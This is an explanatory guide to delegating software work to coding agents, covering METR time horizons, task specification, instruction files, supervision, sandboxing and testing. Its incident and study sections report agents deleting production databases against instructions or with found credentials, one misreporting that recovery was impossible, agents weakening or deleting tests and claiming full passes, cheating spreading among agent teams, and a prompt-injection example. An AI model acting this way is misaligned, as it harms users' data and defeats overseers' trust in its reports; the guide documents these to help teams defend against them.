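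The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who has maintained the shopping app for years might do the same job in twenty minutes, and would overestimate the agent's chances of success by comparing those twenty minutes directly with its horizon.

### How quickly horizons are growing

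The best models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR confirmed in January 2026 with an enlarged set of tasks. By May, the leading models had reached the limit of what that set could measure, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November.

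*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier pace of doubling every seven months. Even specialists have underestimated this growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered this forecast much too conservative.

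The results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best with automatic scoring, which is hard to provide for a research idea.

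### What survives the statistical criticism

Estimates of any one model's horizon are very imprecise. In early March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Later that month, METR found that the estimate dropped to just over 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the drop may simply reflect how much the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks.

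A model's estimated horizon can also fall when the model passes more easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Estimates of the 80% horizon are particularly uncertain. METR found that other reasonable curves could double them for recent models, whereas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that they were about ten times too long.

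Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. A systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's. The growth rate would be less reliable if METR had tended to give the hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

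Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from the models' actual results, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but see no reason to assume that another doubling will represent the same gain in ability on tasks that take weeks. Moss found that four different growth curves fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

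Even allowing for these limitations, agents have rapidly improved at self-contained, automatically scored software tasks. Precise comparisons between two leading models are unreliable, and forecasts several years ahead depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data.

The horizons also may not carry over to other work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter in METR's earlier tests of using a computer by sight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about research tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from the models' scores on a general index, and because some requests in real work may be impossible for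 anyone. Even so, a gap of this size is a strong reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's work.

### Complete projects, and where current models stand

Another way to test agents is to give them whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients paid for. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The index tests whether an agent can deliver something a client would accept, but it is not a measure of programming, because many of the projects involve design, video or architecture.

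The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model's work still fell short on more than half of the projects, but the increase is important evidence that agents are also improving at tasks a computer can't grade.

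Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar verdict when it tested six models on real tasks from its employees' work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

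The best model overall isn't necessarily the best at programming. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Epoch's general index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both models have since been replaced, GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's current model.

Because the rankings are so close and change so quickly, a team can learn more from a small benchmark of its own. It can take a few dozen finished tasks, restore the code to its state before each one, and see what the agent produces. If the code is private, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The team's reviewers can judge the results by their own standards. A sample of that size won't show which of two similar models is better, but it may well show, for example, that the agent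 handles bug reports easily and keeps failing at database changes.

### Which tasks are good candidates

**A checkable result** is probably the most useful feature for a task to have. The discount fix has one, because both the agent and the developer can check in seconds whether an order of exactly $100 costs $90. Moving a program to a new version of a library is often suitable too, even if it affects hundreds of files, because the existing tests show whether everything still works. "Make the checkout page more appealing" can't be checked this way. An agent can still produce five designs, but a person has to choose between them.

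It also matters how much harm an undetected mistake could do. A 50% success rate may be acceptable for tracking down a bug, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, but 98% might be too low for a change to how the app stores card details. METR's January note likewise warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task.

**A clear request** matters because an agent has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down. METR writes its tasks so that a stranger can complete them from the instructions alone, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. On the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a capable agent may do exactly what the issue asks and still fail because nobody mentioned a requirement, such as the one about gift cards. A developer can ask whether a competent freelancer with access to the repository, but not to the team's conversations,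 would know what to do. If not, the task needs more explanation, or a decision from somebody, before an agent starts on it.

**Bounded scope** improves the odds because agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but splitting up a large job helps only if somebody checks the parts. In the example with the 40-hour horizon, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour job and an 80% chance of completing each of five 8-hour parts. If it works through all five unattended and the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that every part is right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer who checks each part before the next one begins can expect about one failure, and can have it repaired before later work depends on it.

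## Handing over a task: instructions, supervision and access

Gaps in a request matter more with an agent than they would with a colleague, because agents seldom ask about them.

### Writing the request

Suppose somebody on the shopping app's team types, "The discount is wrong with gift cards. Please fix it." This could refer to buying gift cards or paying with them. A colleague might remember last week's complaint and know which was meant, but the agent will probably pick one without asking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of real work by open-source developers and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response.

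A usable version of the request might be:

> Gift cards that customers buy shouldn't count towards the $100 discount threshold. To reproduce the fault, put an $80 jacket and a $50 gift card in the basket. The app takes $13 off, but it should take nothing off. If the other goods alone come to $100 or more, take 10% off those goods and charge the gift card in full. Paying with a gift card shouldn't affect the discount. Change only the pricing code and its tests. Leave the free-delivery rule alone and don't add any libraries. Add tests that check the totals for three orders: the jacket and gift card above ($130), a $100 coat with a $50 gift card ($140), and a $100 coat paid for with a gift card ($90). Then run the whole suite. If an existing test contradicts any of this, stop and tell me.

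| Addition | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Steps that show the fault | A repair to the wrong thing, such as payment by gift card |
| Expected behaviour | A guess at a business rule that nobody wrote down |
| Limits | A rewritten checkout, changed delivery charges or a new library to maintain |
| Acceptance tests | A report of success based only on tests that repeat the agent's own misreading |
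| When to stop | An edit to an old test that makes the conflict disappear |

The second test matters because an agent could pass the first one by removing the discount from every order that contains a gift card.

Writing all this takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile for a job that might otherwise come back wrong, but not for fixing a spelling mistake. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, give an idea of a sensible length. They needed clear tasks for a benchmark, but many of the old pull requests they used had vague descriptions, and some had none. They had an agent write a new description for each under six headings: description, steps to reproduce, expected behaviour, observed behaviour, specification and additional information. The new descriptions averaged 212 words, for changes of about 120 lines.

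For a larger task, the developer can ask for a plan before the agent edits anything. Users seem to find this a natural time to step in. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, the tool call that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. A wrong plan is also easy to correct because there is no code to undo.

### Project instruction files

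Some instructions apply to every task, so developers put them in a file that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of each session. The usual name is AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The shopping app's file might include these lines:

```
- Store all prices as whole cents.
- After changing prices, run "make test-pricing" (1 minute).
  The full suite takes 25 minutes. Run it once, at the end.
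- Never edit files in generated/. Change the templates instead.
```

More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file. In the 12 projects that Gloaguen and colleagues examined, the files averaged 641 words, and eight of them included an overview of the code. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on 2,303 files, which found that developers kept updating them through small edits, mostly about what the software does and how to work on it. They rarely set requirements for qualities such as security or speed.

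The updates are important because agents follow these files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. If a team changes its test command and forgets to update the file, its agents will probably keep trying the old command. A simple precaution is to update the file in the same pull request that changes what it describes.

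However, following the instructions did not clearly make agents more successful. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from projects with their own instruction files. Files written by the project's developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Files generated by the agents lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, which could also be chance. The agents' files raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project, but the overviews in the files didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner.

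A second experiment, with newer models, also found no clear effect of context files on success. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks each, three times per condition. Claude Code passed 53% of runs without instructions and 56% with the full file in every prompt, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. But the near misses suggest a reason why the files didn't clearly help. In one, the agent had to renew a login before it expired and instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A list of project conventions would not have corrected that poor design choice.

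The evidence on speed and cost is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file finished in a median of 70 seconds, compared with 99 without one, and produced 20% fewer output tokens on average. One of Khatri's projects may help explain why this conflicts with the higher costs in the other study. The file for that project included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. That comparison covers only five tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is plausible that a file saves time when it contains something the agent would otherwise learn slowly, and adds work when it doesn't.

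A short, handwritten file of facts that are hard to discover from the code is therefore probably more useful than a generated overview of the project. It may also have benefits that these experiments could not detect, because they measured only whether the code passed its tests. METR's maintainers rejected some changes that worked but ignored the project's conventions, and a line in the file such as "store all prices as whole cents" might prevent that. A team can check whether the file helps by running its own small benchmark with and without it.

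### Watching the agent or leaving it to work

A developer who works interactively can stop a mistake early but has to stay with the agent while it works. Letting the agent work autonomously frees that time, but the developer can't correct anything until the end.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how much attention an agent can save. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI recruited 20 students who regularly used Copilot, most with at least three years of professional programming experience. In April and May 2025, each student spent 40 minutes on a task with Copilot, which then offered autocomplete and chat, and 40 minutes on a similar task with OpenHands, All Hands AI's own agent. The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Successful solutions took an average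 of 25.1 minutes of the user's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

The second comparison is less impressive than it looks. The 12.5 minutes exclude the time the agent spent working, and the average including that time was 27.9 minutes. The saving is real only if the user can do something else while the agent works, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there". The averages also cover only successful attempts, so they compare partly different people and tasks. And 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, which matters if they have to maintain the code later. The study is useful evidence that delegation can reduce the attention a task needs, but it compared an agent with an older kind of assistant, so it can't show whether to supervise an agent closely.

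Records of everyday use show how often people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with agents and links it to their commits. In the first release, from April 2026, which had about 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. This figure is widely quoted, but it rose to 59.4% in the September version, which has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Better models may account for some of the increase, but the mix of projects and agents also changed.

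To calculate this share, the researchers replayed every edit in order and counted how many of the lines an agent had ever written were in the final commit. Users deleted most of the missing lines before committing, and these deletions made up about 30% of everything the agents wrote. In 92 of 100 such deletions that the researchers checked by hand, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. The 59.4% figure does not measure how much of the agents' work was useful, because an abandoned draft may still have helped the user decide what they wanted. The sample also probably makes the agents look better than they were, because sessions whose results the user abandoned completely usually left no record.

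Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that something was broken in about 46% of turns. Including the turns they interrupted, the total was half. The rate was similar whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it. Most turns were short, with a median of about 20 seconds, so even people who had the agent write all the code were usually steering it. A developer who leaves an agent alone for two hours can't make these corrections along the way, although a fuller request would have made some of them unnecessary.

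The study also reports costs, but these can't show whether sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it to the agent. Sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both contributed. Those 100 lines include the ones the person wrote, and the costs exclude the person's time.

A 2025 Microsoft study that Bhati summarises gives more direct support for staying involved. Nineteen developers used an interactive agent on 33 real issues and resolved about half of them. Those who worked through an issue step by step did better than those who handed it over all at once. Today's agents can complete much longer tasks unaided, so this advantage may well have shrunk for routine work.

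The better choice depends on how often an unattended attempt fails. Suppose fixing a bug with an interactive agent takes 20 minutes of a developer's attention. With an autonomous agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing a fuller request and 7 minutes reviewing the result, plus another 20 minutes redoing the work interactively if the result is unusable. The expected time is 12 minutes plus 20 times the failure rate, so autonomous work takes less attention if fewer than 40% of attempts fail. This assumes that the review catches every failure. The comparison suggests leaving an agent alone with familiar, testable jobs such as the gift-card fix, and staying with it when the developer expects to discover the requirements along the way.

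### One agent or several

Developers can run several agents at once, sometimes without deciding to. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent. Separate jobs are fairly easy to run side by side if each agent has its own branch and copy of the files. Dividing a single product among agents is riskier, partly because the product as a whole may go unchecked.

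*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with tasks that forced a choice between safety and a business goal. In one, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

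The researchers gave this job either to a single agent or to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coding agents, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance as a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will perform.

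The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases, but this also made them cheaper to run, so they were not simply worse. The researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent had the whole problem in view. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Many kept to their own part. This is reasonable for an agent working alone, because its user wouldn't want it rewriting files outside its assignment, but in the teams it meant that no agent took responsibility for the overall result.

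When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the single agent's average lead on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The link was much weaker for the recommender task. A language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and a group chat helped only some models. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole product, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the complete system before dividing up the work. The document on its own did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents'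 choices more cautious.

All the models were versions of Claude, and few software tasks contain such a stark conflict, so these gaps won't be the same size in ordinary work. But the remedy is easy to copy. If three agents are changing the shopping app's discounts, currencies and receipts, one of them should also be responsible for placing a complete order in yen with a gift card, and have permission to fix whatever goes wrong.

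### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent will usually follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "Don't touch the customer database", but nothing forces it to. If the agent has no password for the database, the instruction matters much less.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), it then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it himself.

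Replit lacked a safeguard separating development, where people try things out, from production, the live system that customers use. After the incident, it began automatically separating the development and production databases. It also improved its system for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

**A sandbox** provides this kind of barrier for the agent's whole working environment. It is an isolated computer, or part of one, where the agent can run commands without reaching anything else. Khatri's experiment used a strict sandbox that restricted outgoing network connections, made GitHub unreachable, contained no passwords and blocked the commands for committing code and sending it elsewhere. Everyday work usually needs a few openings, for example to download libraries, and each one slightly increases the harm the agent could do. Connected tools such as MCP servers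 need their own limits.

**Separate credentials** limit what an agent can do outside the sandbox. Their absence was central to an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a password problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

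Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that it did, but admits that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. The project's written rules against destructive commands didn't prevent the deletion, but a token that could only change web addresses would have, and so would keeping the broad token somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

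**Backups** should survive the loss of the data they protect. PocketOS lost access to the volume's backups along with the database and had to use a three-month-old copy, so its customers arrived at work on Saturday without their recent bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. At the time, it allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no time to undo the same deletion requested by a program. It now allows 48 hours for both.

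When their users questioned them, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken. These explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates them as it does any other text and may have no reliable record of why it produced the earlier command. The access settings are easier to determine and to fix.

**Approval prompts** make the harness wait for a person before it runs a command. They help only if that person understands what the command will do. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online-course platform, describes losing two and a half years of students' work on 26 February 2026. Claude Code was removing duplicate cloud resources when it proposed a single command to delete everything on a list. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. But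 the agent had just replaced the list with an older one from a file Grigorev had supplied, and the older list included the live platform. The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

Grigorev now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps backups outside the system that manages the rest of his infrastructure, and a program restores one every night to check that it works. Approving every command would be impractical for most developers, and people who see prompts every minute soon stop reading them. A better approach is to let an agent read files and run tests freely inside a sandbox, and to require approval only for actions that affect live systems or are hard to undo. The prompt should also show what will change, because "Delete 14 resources, including the production database"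 is much harder to approve by accident than a one-word command.

Text planted by an attacker can make an agent misuse its access and harm its user, even when the user's request is harmless. This is called **prompt injection**. It works because the model receives the request, the files and any web pages as one long text, and can't always tell its user's instructions from planted ones. For example, an agent fixing a bug might read a public report that contains an instruction to copy the project's passwords into its reply. The instruction could also be in a web page, a library's documentation or the output of a connected tool.

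Training makes models less likely to follow such instructions, but it doesn't always work. The danger is greatest when an agent can read text from strangers, has access to secrets and can send information out. Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder. An agent that handles public bug reports, for example, could work in a sandbox with no passwords and return its changes as a draft pull request. Somebody should read that draft before any automatic process with wider access runs the code, since planted instructions could have affected what the agent wrote.

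## Checking whether the agent's code is correct

Suppose an agent returns this Python function for the gift-card request, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def order_total(goods, gift_cards):
    if goods >= 10000:
        goods = goods - 1000
    return goods + gift_cards
```

The function passes all three tests in the request, but it takes off $10 instead of 10%, so a $200 coat costs $190 when it should cost $180. The tests miss the mistake because every discounted order in them is for exactly $100 of goods, and 10% of $100 is $10.

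Developers have several other ways to check a change. The table lists them roughly from the cheapest to the strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | Would it catch the $10 mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and static analysis | The code is well formed and has no known warning signs | No |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that somebody once tested still works | Only if an old test has a larger order |
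| New tests | The new behaviour is right for the chosen inputs | Only with an order above $100 |
| Generated inputs | A general rule holds for thousands of inputs | Yes, if the rule concerns the size of the discount |
| Comparison with a reference program | Two programs agree on the inputs tried | Yes, if the other program is right |
| Review by another model | The model found no serious fault | Probably |
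| Review by a person | The reviewer found the change acceptable | Probably, if they read that line |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification for every input | Yes, if the specification says 10% |

### Checks that run automatically

Compiling translates code into a form the computer can run, and it fails if the code breaks the rules of the language. Static analysis looks for warning signs without running the code, such as a variable that never receives a value. Bhati describes how GitHub scans agents' changes for patterns typical of security holes, libraries with known vulnerabilities, and passwords left in the code. These scans don't check the code against the shop's rules, so they can't detect a wrong discount.

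Running the existing test suite shows whether a change has broken anything the suite covers. An old test with a $250 order would fail here. A new test is most convincing if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because the failure shows that the test can detect the fault.

In property-based testing, a developer states a general rule and a program checks it on thousands of generated inputs. For example, doubling the goods in an order of $100 or more with no gift cards should double the total to within a cent. The function above breaks this rule on the first input. The hard part is thinking of rules that are true and likely to expose a mistake.

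An older program can also supply the expected answers. The app's previous pricing code was wrong about gift cards but right about other orders, so running both versions on last year's orders without gift cards would reveal the mistake. This method is especially useful for rewrites, which usually have to behave like the original. But a difference isn't always a fault, since the two versions are supposed to differ on orders with gift cards. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that somebody still has to judge differences against the stated requirements.

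### How many passing changes are wrong

How much to trust a change that passes its tests depends on how often the agent writes correct code, as well as on the quality of the tests. Suppose 70 of every 100 changes are correct, and that 98% of the correct changes and 10% of the wrong ones pass. The other 2% of correct changes fail because of faulty or unreliable tests. Then 68.6 correct changes and 3 wrong ones pass, so about 4% of the passing changes are wrong. If half of the wrong changes pass instead, that share rises to about 18%.

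In general, if *r* is the share of changes that are right, *a* the share of right changes that pass and *b* the share of wrong changes that pass, then:

```
share of passing changes that are wrong
    = (1 − r) × b / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)
```

| Changes that are right | Wrong changes that pass | Share of passing changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 10% | 4% |
| 70% | 50% | 18% |
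| 40% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 50% | 43% |

Weak tests may be good enough for work the agent nearly always gets right, but even fairly strong tests miss a worrying share of mistakes on unfamiliar work.

Real test suites can let through as many wrong changes as in the 18% example. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 changes by 39 agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers examined 60 of the rejected changes and reclassified eight as correct, mostly because a test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the wording of a message. Many of the others were debatable for similar reasons. But three of 30 changes that had passed both sets of tests were wrong.

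### Tests written by the agent

Agents usually write tests as they work, but these are weaker evidence than tests written by someone else. An agent's tests repeat any misreading of the request, and the agent may choose inputs that its code already handles, such as another order of exactly $100.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often an agent's checks provide evidence about the bug it is fixing. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit, in 643 attempts at 110 tasks, and reran each one on the original faulty code. A check that also passes on the faulty code can't show that the bug is fixed. For instance, if dates appear in the wrong format for some countries, a test that only confirms the output is text will pass before and after the repair. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46% gave no useful information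 about the bug. In 23.8% of attempts without extra feedback, the agent finished with no better evidence than such checks.

A simple remedy is to run the agent's test on the old code and tell the agent the result. This reduced the share of attempts that ended with only uninformative checks by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a general reminder to consider the evidence. It made no detectable difference to how many bugs the agent fixed, so it may mainly help whoever decides whether to trust the result.

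Developers can also break the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail, which is the idea behind mutation testing. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers took a function that processes emails and replaced its whole body with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they covered only a case in which the working function also returned zero. A test that checked whether the function deleted or moved a message would have failed.

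Tests caught fewer faults when their author had already seen the faulty program than when they were written independently, according to work by Konstantinou and colleagues that Xu and Wu cite. A team can therefore have a fresh agent session write tests from the request alone, and have a person supply the expected amounts. Generated tests also need filtering. In an evaluation at Instagram that Bhati summarises, 75% of the tests from Meta's generator built correctly, 57% passed reliably and only 25% exercised code that the existing tests had missed.

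### Passing the tests by cheating

One form of reward hacking, or passing the tests without solving the problem, is to fit the code to a particular test. If an agent finds a test for a $200 order, it could add two lines to the faulty function and leave the prices of other large orders wrong:

```python
    if goods == 20000:
        return 18000 + gift_cards
```

The agent can also alter the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent assigned to repair failing tests. It replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that accepted almost any value, deleted another test after several failed repairs, and reported a final pass rate of 100%. Merely reading the tests is usually legitimate, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count it as reward hacking.

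Measured rates of reward hacking vary with the model and the task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers older models, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Bhati cites a rate of 13.8% for runs on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are very long.

More recent models also cheat in some settings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in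 the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Cheating then spread through a shared file of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the file still cheated. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

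The effect also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given an empty file for the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave the agents a test they could pass only by cheating. Cheating is probably much rarer in ordinary work, where most tests can be passed without it.

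As simple precautions, a team can keep a few tests where the agent can't read them, require a person to approve any edit to an existing test, and tell agents to report tests that seem wrong. Warnings between agents also helped. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was marked as accepted in the file, so removing cheats from shared records is better than just labeling them.

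### Review by another model

More than one in five code reviews on GitHub already involve an AI agent, according to the company's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. A useful reviewer has to find real faults without raising too many false alarms, but most studies measure only one of the two.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results on finding bugs. They took 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, traced each to the change that introduced it, and had AI reviewers examine that change without telling them there was a bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

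Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and together with the AI they would have caught 82.1%. The human figure reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't show that Claude is the better reviewer. On 800 further tasks from two large company repositories, the AI reviewers' results were up to 25.5% lower, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

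Older models and simpler review programs do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2*, by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), reports that the best reviewers found about a third of known defects. The commercial product Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that evaluates a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible may therefore overestimate how many bugs it catches.

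Security faults are a harder test because the reviewer has to explain how an attack could work. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real vulnerabilities from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who acted on that explanation might leave the vulnerability unfixed.

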